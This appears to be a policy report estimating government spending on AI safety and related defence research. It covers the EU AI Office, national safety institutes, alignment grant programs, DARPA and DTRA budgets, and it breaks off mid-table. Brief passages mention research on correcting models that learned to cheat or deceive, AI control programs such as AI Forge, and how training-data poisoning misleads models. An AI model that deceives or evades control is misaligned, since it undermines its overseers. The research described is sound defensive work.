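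The AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and require access to them. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers of the riskiest models must also address dangers such as cyber attacks, loss of control and help with making biological weapons. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

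Comparing the AI Office with AISI by budget alone is misleading, because the Office has regulatory powers while AISI has to negotiate for access to unreleased models. But the Office also has to pay for work that a testing institute doesn't do, such as handling complaints, running investigations and setting fines. An extra million euros may therefore fund fewer tests at the AI Office than at AISI, even if it does more to change what companies do.

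The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the AI Office was not really a safety institute, because the Commission had designed it to enforce the AI Act and added an institute's duties later. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head of AI safety, while the US institute had hired one within 74 days. The think tank suggested that the office might do better to concentrate on the law and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. The safety unit now has about 40 people, so the criticism of its staffing is much weaker, but the criticism of the office's design still holds, and its duties as a regulator have grown since.

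The law that expanded those duties has entered into force, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A European Parliament summary says the Commission will give the office "adequate human, financial and technical resources" but doesn't name a sum. The Commission estimated in its proposal that 38 additional posts were needed, and McNeil (2026) reported the same number in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* when enforcement began. According to Politis, the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available across the two units during 2027, which would bring their combined staff to about 111.

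Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued for at least 200 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would cost about €29 million a year at the Commission's rate per person. Recruiting has been an obstacle as well as money, and the office lost at least two people to AISI in 2025.

The Commission again planned to pay for the expansion from within the Digital Europe Programme. In 2027 most of the money would come from the program's budget line for artificial intelligence, so the EU would enforce its AI law partly with money it had set aside to support AI.

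### The €9 million contract

The clearest EU spending under the narrow definition is a set of outside contracts worth about €9 million. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk from general-purpose models. The contractors are to hold workshops on how the harm could occur and develop ways to test for it. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €2 million for cyber attacks and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

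FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, leads the group that won the weapons contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will last three years and includes testing how much advanced models could help someone make such weapons. If the other lots also last three years, the EU is spending about €3 million a year on all the lots, including €600,000 on loss of control.

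Forty employees in the safety unit would cost about €6 million a year. Adding the contracts brings EU spending to roughly €9 million ($11 million) under the narrow definition, about the same as CAISI's. Under the broad definition, 111 employees and the contracts would cost about €19 million ($23 million) in 2027.

### Canada, Singapore and Australia

Canada has the simplest budget of the smaller institutes. Its government allocated C$50 million for the five years from 2024 to 2029, according to the Centre for Future Generations, or C$10 million a year (about US$7 million at C$1 = US$0.72). The think tank called this funding modest but stable. That stability is an advantage over the US CAISI, whose funding depends on a new vote in Congress every year.

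Singapore built its institute out of the Digital Trust Centre, which opened in June 2022 with a grant of S$50 million ($37 million). The center tests AI models, studies how to design them safely and works on ways to show where AI-generated content came from. Spread over five years, the grant would come to S$10 million ($7 million) a year and run out in 2027. But the money predates the institute, some of it went to other work, and the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much was left in 2024.

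In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government committed A$29.9 million to an institute that would test new AI systems and share information about their risks. Australian budgets usually set out four years of spending. If this sum covers four years, the institute has about A$7.5 million a year, or about $5 million at A$1 = $0.66.

### Countries without a usable figure

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. It works on how to test AI models and on possible standards. France gave a similar job to an AI Evaluation Center run by two existing public bodies, Inria (the national institute for computer science) and LNE (the national measurement laboratory). Neither country had announced a budget by September 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy. The Centre for Future Generations lists the funding of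 both as "unclear".

Neither organization gives a figure for South Korea or India. South Korea had joined the international network of institutes by 2024 but had published few details of its plans. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, place India in a second wave of institutes, along with Germany, Brazil and Israel. All of these countries may well spend public money on testing AI. But when an institute is part of a larger agency or laboratory, the host can pay for the institute's staff and computers from its general budget without listing the spending under the institute's name.

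The same problem is worse for China, whose counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and research organizations. Public money for their safety work probably sits in their ordinary research budgets, where outsiders can't separate it from the rest. A world total that omits China for lack of data therefore doesn't imply that China spends nothing.

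### A world total

The narrow column below uses budgets for 2026/27 or the nearest available annual rate. The broad column covers the following year, because Britain will probably not start spending its October 2026 money on AI defenses until April 2027.

| Body | Basis | Narrow, 2026/27 ($ million) | Broad, 2027/28 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million for AISI; £212 million with the October 2026 package | 80 | 282 |
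| United States | CAISI's $10 million ceiling | 10 | 10 |
| European Union | Estimate from staff numbers and contracts | 11 | 23 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 | 7 |
| Singapore | S$50 million, assumed to cover five years | 7 | 7 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, assumed to cover four years | 5 | 5 |
| Japan, France, South Korea, India, China | No usable figure | – | – |
| **Total** | | **120** | **334** |

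Britain accounts for two-thirds of the narrow total. Only the British and American entries, $90 million together, are budgets for a single year. The other $30 million is estimated, either from an assumption about staff costs or by dividing a multi-year sum evenly across the years.

The narrow total falls to about $106 million if Singapore has already spent its grant and only the outside contracts count for the EU. It rises to about $165 million if the AI Office's whole staff counts as safety spending, which adds $17 million, and if Japan, France, South Korea and India each spend as much as Canada, which adds another $28 million. A reasonable range is therefore $105 million to $165 million a year, excluding China. The top of that range is 7% of what Congress enacted for nuclear nonproliferation in FY2026.

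AISI's extra £120 million would change the total more than most of these assumptions do. If it arrives over three years from 2027/28 and nothing else changes, it will add $53 million a year and bring the narrow total to about $173 million.

The broad total is much less certain, and 84% of it is British. The total rises to about $434 million a year if Britain spends the October package over two years instead of three, and falls to about $283 million a year if Britain takes four.

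The table also omits the national authorities in the EU's 27 member states, which enforce the AI Act for most AI systems outside the AI Office's reach. No combined figure exists for their budgets, but if each country employed ten people at the Commission's cost per head, they would add $47 million a year, twice the EU's entry. The American entry covers only CAISI, and including the rest of NIST's AI work would add $45 million. Both totals also exclude alignment research grants from other public bodies, such as ARIA in Britain.

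## Public grants for alignment research

Governments also pay universities and nonprofits to do alignment research. Five British, American and Canadian programs together provide about $45 million a year of public money for this and closely related research. Half of that comes from one British program, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which has since shifted toward cybersecurity.

### AISI's Alignment Project and Challenge Fund

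The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so about one in thirteen succeeded. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and would average £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the full £27 million.

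The winning projects come from eight countries and many fields besides computer science, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and control over an AI system's memory could shape its behavior. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

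The grants are short by academic standards. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends four to six months for projects AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for the program in general. One applicant objected that starting within two weeks of the decision left no time to hire. AISI replied that applicants could build hiring time into their plans. The grants cover salaries, travel, software and some overheads, and AISI normally pays them monthly in arrears. Instead of a grant, companies may receive venture capital in return for shares.

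Some of the £27 million is private, including £5.6 million (21%) from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud company and several philanthropic funds also contributed, but AISI's announcement doesn't give their shares. The public funders are AISI, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Together they contributed at most £21.4 million. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the £27 million includes those credits, the public share is no more than £16.4 million.

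In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to open a second round of applications that summer. It later dropped the plan. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. The £27 million is therefore better treated as a one-time sum spread over about two years than as an annual budget.

The UK AI Security Institute launched its £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 and opened it to researchers worldwide. The fund can support at least 25 projects, but only part of it pays for alignment research.

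### What one grant buys

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has an Alignment Project grant to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. For example, a model might almost always refuse to help with a crime but occasionally help when the request is unusual.

Suppose one model breaks its rules once in 100,000 conversations and another once in 10 million. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts on each will probably see no failures from either, and so can't tell which is safer. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 conversations. At a million conversations a day, the first model would fail about ten times daily and the second about once every ten days.

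Jiang plans to use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta AI institute where Jiang is a fellow. Flood engineers use such tools to plan for floods larger than any on record. They measure how quickly floods become rarer as they get bigger, then extend the pattern. A researcher could similarly score how close each of a model's answers comes to breaking a rule, then estimate the rate of real violations from the near misses. The estimate would be wrong if real violations had different causes from near misses, for example if they happened only when an attacker used a particular trick.

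Jiang's grant from CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, is C$165,000 (about $119,000) for one year, with a possible second year, computing resources and expert support. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four such grants. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes CIFAR grants of C$100,000 that support up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year. At that rate, Jiang's grant would pay for about three researchers for a year.

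### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project, and ARIA is its only announced funder. The program began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027, according to its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a statement of its aims. Its funding averages about £17 million a year.

The program is based on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets certain requirements instead of testing it on examples. Researchers first write a mathematical model of the system, such as a power grid and the software that controls it. They then write a specification, for instance that the probability of a blackout must stay below a certain level. An AI system searches for a proof that the grid meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Checking is much easier than searching, so nobody has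 to trust the AI system that found the proof. People still have to get the model and the specification right, because a proof about an inaccurate model may not hold for the real grid.

ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. Ammann says ARIA changed its plan because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

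ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the specialized machine learning that the original plan needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that general-purpose models were likely to gain many of the same abilities anyway. He thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline and moved the money to its verification tools.

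ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program now concentrates on cybersecurity. It invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. The earlier grants were more theoretical. Many of the projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are in branches of mathematics such as category theory, at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa.

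How much of this is still alignment research is debatable. Verification can help people stay in control of an AI system by catching dangerous mistakes in its work, whatever its aims, but it doesn't change those aims. Protecting software from attackers is closer to cyber defense, which is part of the broad definition of AI safety spending. The theoretical work on specifying safe behavior fits the narrow definition better than the newer security projects do.

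### The US National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, opened an AI safety program in February 2023. The agency planned to award $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024, to about nine projects a year, according to its funding call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

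Applicants had to state precisely what "safe" meant for their system and provide rigorous evidence that the system met that standard. NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers and projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. The failures it wanted to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair description of misalignment.

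NSF awarded $10.9 million to the first 11 projects in 2023. At least six are about robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous systems. A University of Virginia team, for example, looks for rare but realistic traffic situations that cause self-driving software to fail. Most of the projects have little to do with chatbots or other general-purpose AI, and only two are explicitly about AI that generates text or other sequences. One of those two, at Harvard, seeks mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended.

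This program also mixes public and private money. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. That grant is probably part of the planned $20 million, in which case taxpayers would provide $15 million. NSF has archived the call for proposals, and the last application deadline was in January 2024.

### Canada's research program

The Canadian government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run a research program for the country's AI safety institute. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million of it to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The four Alignment Project grants, worth C$660,000 in their first year, followed in February 2026. In March, CIFAR announced just over C$1 million for eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).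 These awards total about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the C$27 million.

Much of the Canadian research is on harms that AI already causes. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the program's directors planned to start with current and emerging risks and leave aside possible longer-term threats to humanity's survival. One project is developing a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. This is useful safety research, but not alignment research in the usual sense. Linglong Kong's Alignment Project grant comes much closer, since Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that has learned to cheat or deceive.

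### An annual total

Converting these sums to annual figures requires assumptions about when researchers will spend the money. The table spreads each British grant program evenly over its likely length and the NSF awards over four years. For Canada, it uses the 2025 awards to avoid counting the country's Alignment Project grants twice.

| Program | Total | Known private share | Period | Public money per year ($ million) |
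|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £5.6 million | 2 years, assumed | up to 14 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | – | 2 years, assumed | 3 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | – | 3.5 years | 22 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, planned | $5 million | 4 years, assumed | 4 |
| CIFAR program | C$2.4 million | – | 2025 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | **45** |

The $45 million estimate for these five programs is generous. It falls to about $38 million if half of the Alignment Project's remaining £21.4 million is private, and to about $16 million if Safeguarded AI also counts as cyber defense. The estimate also includes all of the NSF and Canadian projects, many of which are only loosely related to alignment. However, it leaves out DARPA's research on reliable AI, EU research grants and any alignment work that universities pay for from general research funding.

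Even the generous figure is only about 2% of what Congress appropriated for nuclear nonproliferation in FY2026. But that figure is large for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Adding the $45 million to the $120 million that national institutes spend under the narrow definition could count some of the same money twice. AISI probably pays for the Challenge Fund and its part of the Alignment Project from its own budget, and CIFAR's money came through the Canadian institute. Only the ARIA and NSF programs, which total $26 million a year, are clearly separate from the institutes' spending. Adding them would raise the narrow total to about $146 million, or to $124 million if Safeguarded AI belongs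 only under the broad definition.

### The share of public AI research

Based on these figures, Britain appears to spend a larger share of its public AI research money on alignment than the United States does. UKRI has £1.6 billion for AI over four years, or £400 million a year. The three British programs provide up to £30 million a year of public money, mostly from outside UKRI's budget. That is about 7% of UKRI's AI budget and the programs' funding combined, or about 3% without Safeguarded AI. Some of the money goes to researchers abroad, so the share that supports work in Britain is lower.

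The US NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in FY2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The first $10.9 million of safety grants equals at most 1.4% of that, or about 1% without Open Philanthropy's likely share. This comparison covers only one agency in one year, and NSF may also fund safety research through its other AI programs.

The annual total will probably fall soon unless governments start new programs. The Alignment Project's first grants should end by about early 2028, Safeguarded AI finishes in December 2027, and the last four-year NSF grants run out around 2028. AISI could replace some of this money with the extra £120 million it received in October 2026, but the government has not announced how much will go to outside researchers.

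## DARPA

The $45 million total for alignment research leaves out DARPA, the US military's funder of high-risk research. DARPA's budget is far larger than that of any AI safety program. Part of it pays for research on making AI reliable and secure, so DARPA belongs in the comparison both as a defense research agency and as a funder of AI safety.

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union surprised American planners by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agency describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". Its research contributed to the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices.

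### Budget

Congress gave DARPA $4.32 billion for FY2026. That is 432 times CAISI's $10 million ceiling and more than seven times DTRA's research budget. The figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which groups research by how close it is to practical use.

| Type of research ($ million) | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 366 | 345 | 388 |
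| Applied research | 1,520 | 1,738 | 2,099 |
| Advanced technology development | 2,254 | 2,109 | 2,439 |
| Management support | 269 | 129 | 113 |
| **Total** | **4,409** | **4,322** | **5,039** |

Basic research is meant to produce knowledge rather than a particular product. Applied research is aimed at a known military need, and advanced technology development involves building and testing prototypes. Basic research gets only 8% of the FY2026 budget. Management support was higher in FY2025 mainly because it included $130 million for research by small businesses, which has no entry in the later years.

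The FY2026 column leaves out $467 million that DARPA plans to spend from the 2025 budget reconciliation law, which gave the military one-time money on top of its yearly appropriations. Including it raises the FY2026 total to $4.79 billion and shrinks the increase requested for FY2027 from 17% to 5%. Almost three-quarters of the one-time money is for applied research, so the large FY2027 request for applied research would mostly keep spending at its current level.

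The one-time money is also slow to reach researchers. Almost a year after Congress passed the law, the department had committed only half of its share, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The regular $4.32 billion is therefore better for a yearly comparison.

### How a program works

DARPA pays universities, companies and other organizations to do its research. Each program begins when a program manager, a specialist, picks a problem and decides what a solution would have to achieve. DARPA then publishes a call for proposals and chooses the research teams. A typical program has one manager and lasts three to five years, according to Granted AI (2026), a company that tracks grant opportunities. Programs commonly cost tens of millions of dollars.

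The teams only have to show that an idea can work. If they succeed, a military service or a company takes over and develops it into a finished product. Managers can also pay for a small early study, called a "seedling", to find out whether an unlikely idea deserves a full program. DARPA runs contests too, with prizes of up to $10 million, which is the most that CAISI can receive in a year.

A four-year program costing $40 million would also match CAISI's ceiling, at $10 million a year. It would use about 0.2% of DARPA's budget.

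### The AI share of the budget

DARPA spent $322 million on AI research in FY2024 and an estimated $324 million in FY2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The FY2025 figure is 7% of DARPA's budget and about a seventh of the total that federal agencies reported for research mainly about AI.

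For FY2026 the administration proposed cutting DARPA's AI spending by 25% to $242 million. DARPA's spending on electronics for computing would rise by 37% to $1.0 billion, four times the amount for AI.

The actual cut may be smaller. The administration sent its FY2026 request to Congress in May 2025, and the National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to spend more on high-priority computing research than they first propose. The figures also include only projects that are mainly about AI. For most other agencies, the supplement adds an estimate of the AI work within projects on subjects such as cybersecurity, but it has no such estimate for DARPA, so DARPA's real spending on AI is probably higher.

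The Pentagon's budget tables don't show how much DARPA spends on AI, because they have no separate line for it. Eight lines cover all of the agency's research in FY2026. They average about $520 million each and have names such as "Warfighting Performance". One of them funds AI along with electronics, quantum science, new materials, communications and cybersecurity, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*.

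DARPA's budget is also hard to compare from year to year because the agency regrouped its budget lines for FY2026. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) describes two projects worth $1.4 billion in that year's request. Both appear as new, with no earlier spending, although they absorb work DARPA was already funding under another name.

None of these documents separates research on reliable and secure AI from research on more capable AI. But the reliable and secure part would exceed CAISI's $10 million budget if it made up more than about 4% of the $242 million.

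### Programs on reliable and secure AI

At least four DARPA programs have aimed to make AI systems more dependable or harder to attack. The Pentagon's research tables don't list a separate amount for any of them, so the only known costs are those of individual contracts.

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, studied inputs that fool AI systems. An attacker who has a copy of an image-recognition model can calculate which small changes to a picture would push the model toward a wrong answer. The changes may be too slight for a person to notice, or may look like harmless stickers on a road sign. Engineers can train a model to resist one known trick, but attackers then look for another, so GARD looked for defenses against whole classes of attack.

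SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) develops ways to find security weaknesses in AI systems that the military already uses but can't yet assess well. In February 2026 DARPA awarded a $3.9 million SABER contract to the arms company BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data. For instance, if enough pictures of one kind of tank are labeled "truck", the model may learn to overlook that tank.

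GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award, for $4.7 million, from the same month. The two awards total $8.6 million, not far below CAISI's yearly ceiling. This is a minimum for the program, since DARPA said in its call for proposals that it expected to make multiple awards. But the contracts may run for more than a year, so SABER doesn't necessarily cost $8.6 million a year.

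AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do on every input that meets certain conditions, not only on the examples testers chose. For example, an engineer might prove that an image-recognition system makes fewer than a given number of errors on any set of daytime photographs with a certain resolution. The hard part is finding conditions broad enough to be useful but narrow enough to allow a proof.

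A newer program, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. For example, a learned component might identify a vehicle in a photograph, and a reasoning component might then apply rules to decide whether it is a military vehicle. People could check each step of the reasoning, but not necessarily how the learned component identified the vehicle. DARPA wants new methods, as well as software libraries that let the components work together, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

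AIQ and CLARA fit the narrow definition of AI safety spending about as well as NSF's projects on robots and vehicles do. Both programs aim to make AI reliably do what people intend, but neither is mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models. GARD is similar, though it deals only with deliberate attacks.

SABER fits neither definition well. It tests military systems rather than advanced commercial models, and it addresses attacks on AI rather than the use of AI to attack the public. Its methods could still help an institute such as AISI, since commercial models also learn from data that outsiders can alter.

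### AI Forge

The program closest to alignment research is AI Forge. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked DARPA to lead research on AI interpretability, control and robustness, and DARPA launched AI Forge with NSF in June 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement, sets out 15 research challenges in these three areas:

- Interpretability research tries to make an AI system's behavior and decisions understandable to the people who use it, including under the pressure of a military operation.
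- Control research looks for strong evidence that a system stays within set limits, and for ways to keep humans in control of more capable systems in the future.
- Robustness research aims to build AI that keeps working properly while an intelligent opponent attacks it.

Officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges, as did eight leading AI companies. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months because the field changes quickly.

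DARPA (2026) argues that private companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some military needs, such as connecting AI securely to old equipment, but less so for control, since companies also lose customers when their systems misbehave. Still, a company may stop working on control once its product is reliable enough to sell, while a military commander or a government tester may need much stronger evidence of reliability.

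The program is meant to improve safety, but DARPA also expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Some people who work on alignment welcome the military connection. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, calls the program's work a crucial step toward getting alignment research used in government and military systems.

#### Planned projects

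DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Even the smallest would exceed the average grant from AISI's Alignment Project, which is at most £450,000 (about $600,000). DARPA expects to fund several projects each year.

AI Forge's rules are much more restrictive than those of AISI's Alignment Project, which attracted applicants from 42 countries. DARPA expects to limit AI Forge's lead researchers to US citizens and permanent residents. Universities also have to share any intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under an open-source license. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever completed a subcontract within 30 days of being chosen, which suggests it is worried that slow paperwork will use up time in one-year projects.

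Under AI Forge, a nonprofit is to run a forum in which universities, AI companies and government agencies choose, fund and manage the projects. Normally, a DARPA program manager sets the goals in advance, and NSF relies on panels to judge proposals. The companies could provide computing power and access to models that universities can't afford, but they would also help steer research on the control of systems like their own.

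#### Progress and budget

Almost 130 universities and other academic institutions answered the request for information, according to *AI Forge*, DARPA's web page for the program. The responses show plenty of interest but committed neither side to anything. DARPA had planned to launch the forum in summer 2026, but the page, which DARPA updated after receiving the responses, still describes the forum in the future tense.

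DARPA has described the size of individual projects but has not given a total budget for the program or said how the cost will be divided among the agencies and companies. The program came too late to be included in the administration's first FY2026 request, which went to Congress two months before the AI Action Plan appeared. DARPA could still pay for it from one of its broad budget lines, since a few million dollars would be a small part of most of them.

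The planned projects would cost roughly $2.3 million a year if there were three at the minimum price of $750,000, and $24 million if there were eight at $3 million. Four projects at $3 million each would exceed CAISI's budget. At $750,000 each, it would take 14, which is more than "several" usually means.

### One program beside CAISI's budget

The published figures don't prove that any single DARPA program on reliable AI costs more than CAISI. They do show how easily one could:

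| Program | Assumption | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | The two known awards, spread over two years | 4 |
| AI Forge, low | Three projects at $750,000 | 2 |
| AI Forge, high | Eight projects at $3 million | 24 |
| Typical program, low | $20 million over five years | 4 |
| Typical program, high | $90 million over three years | 30 |

CAISI, the federal center for testing AI models, has a budget of $10 million, which falls in the middle of these estimates. A fairly ordinary DARPA program could match that, while a small one would fall well short. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the administration wants for FY2027, only a large DARPA program would have a bigger budget.

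DARPA's programs on reliable AI together very probably cost more than CAISI. For that to be true, AIQ, CLARA and AI Forge would need to average only a little over $3 million a year each. DARPA's largest efforts in other fields are much larger. In October 2026 the Department of War announced about $350 million for quantum computing, according to Newsroom America. Of that, $150 million is a loan from another Pentagon office, which leaves up to $200 million for DARPA's program to assess quantum computers and any other initiatives in the package.

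ARIA, the British agency modeled on DARPA, devotes a much larger share of its budget to AI safety than DARPA does. Its Safeguarded AI program costs an average of £17 million a year, about 8% of ARIA's budget for 2026/27. The same share of DARPA's budget would be over $330 million, more than DARPA reports for all of its AI research.

DARPA's research can't replace CAISI's work, even where DARPA spends more. A DARPA program might produce a better method for finding hidden flaws in a model, but someone would still have to apply it to each new model. CAISI does that kind of testing, so a new method could add to its workload.

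Counting part of DARPA's AI research as safety spending would raise the AI safety total by a much larger percentage than removing it would lower DARPA's budget. If a tenth of the $242 million proposed for DARPA's AI research in FY2026 is for making AI reliable, counting it would add $24 million to the $146 million that the national institutes, ARIA and NSF spend under the narrow definition, an increase of about one-sixth. Taking the same $24 million out of DARPA's budget would reduce it by less than 1%. Even if all of DARPA's proposed AI research counted as safety spending, the narrow total would be $388 million, equal to 9% of DARPA's FY2026 budget.

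## The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and chemical and biological defense

DTRA concentrates on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, whereas DARPA funds research on almost any subject of military interest. DTRA's FY2026 budget of about $1.62 billion is well under half of DARPA's but about 162 times CAISI's $10 million ceiling. Much of the money prepares American forces to fight an enemy that has these weapons, so only a small part of it resembles AI safety work.

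The agency's history helps explain this mixture. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) traces the agency's roots to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A 1946 law split that project between a civilian commission, the forerunner of the Department of Energy, and a military organization that stored and maintained nuclear weapons and trained troops to use them.

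DTRA opened on 1 October 1998. The Pentagon formed it by merging the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which had inherited the military's nuclear work, with the On-Site Inspection Agency, which checked compliance with arms control treaties. The merger also included CTR and the science and technology part of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program. An organization for countering improvised weapons joined in 2016.

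### What the agency does

DTRA's scientists develop sensors, protective technology and software for predicting the effects of weapons. In FY2025, they finished two of three planned tests to improve computer models of what happens when a weapon hits a store of chemical or biological agents. The research directorate has 392 military and civilian staff, according to the fact sheet *DTRA RD By the Numbers* (2026), and answers more than 1,100 requests a year for technical help, many from military commands. Its FY2026 research budget is about $1.5 million per employee, so most of the money must go to outside laboratories, universities and companies.

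The agency's treaty inspectors check that Russian reactors once used to make weapons plutonium stay shut down. They also escort foreign inspectors around American sites. The United States has destroyed all the chemical weapons it originally declared, and DTRA staff have been accompanying international inspectors while a plant in Kentucky disposes of the remaining waste.

Other staff help keep America's own nuclear weapons safe. They organize mock attacks to test the weapons' physical security, oversee the Navy's and Air Force's nuclear inspections, and rehearse the response to an accident. DTRA also runs exercises for US and allied forces and helps military planners choose targets and weapons.

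### DTRA's budget

The largest figure for DTRA's budget is $2.35 billion, the total budgetary resources in its FY2025 financial report. That is a third more than Congress granted for the year:

| Source of DTRA's resources, FY2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Appropriations for the year | 1,760 |
| Money left over from earlier years | 523 |
| Payments for work done for others | 64 |
| **Total** | **2,348** |

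DTRA's total resources are a poor basis for comparing years because they include money left over from earlier years. The agency ended FY2025 with $485 million uncommitted. Some of that money carries over into the next year's resources, so adding the two years' totals would count it twice. The $64 million comes mainly from other government bodies that pay DTRA for its services, and it may already appear in their budgets.

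Appropriations are a better measure. The figures below come from the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit O-1* (2026), which covers operating accounts, and from the research tables that also list DARPA's budget.

| Account ($ million) | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 638 | 582 | 710 |
| Operations | 839 | 684 | 638 |
| Cyber operations | 53 | 69 | 73 |
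| CTR | 296 | 283 | 221 |
| **Total** | **1,826** | **1,618** | **1,642** |

The FY2025 total is $66 million higher than the appropriations in the financial report, probably because the two documents treat transfers and cancelled funds differently. The table omits equipment purchases, but DTRA's accounts show less than $9 million in procurement costs for FY2025.

Without CTR, which has its own line in the Pentagon's budget, DTRA's FY2026 total is $1,336 million.

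The total barely changes in the FY2027 request, but the administration wants to move money from operations and CTR to research. Advanced technology development would gain $135 million, more than research as a whole, because some of the smaller research lines would shrink.

Wars have also changed the agency's budget. Its operating account reached $837 million in FY2018, including $315 million in extra funding for operations abroad, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* (2019). A single year's budget can therefore be a misleading guide to the country's normal spending on countering these weapons.

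### The Chemical and Biological Defense Program

The Pentagon has a separate Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which develops detectors, protective clothing and medical countermeasures for the armed forces. Its FY2026 research budget is $1,118 million, almost twice DTRA's.

| Research stage ($ million) | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
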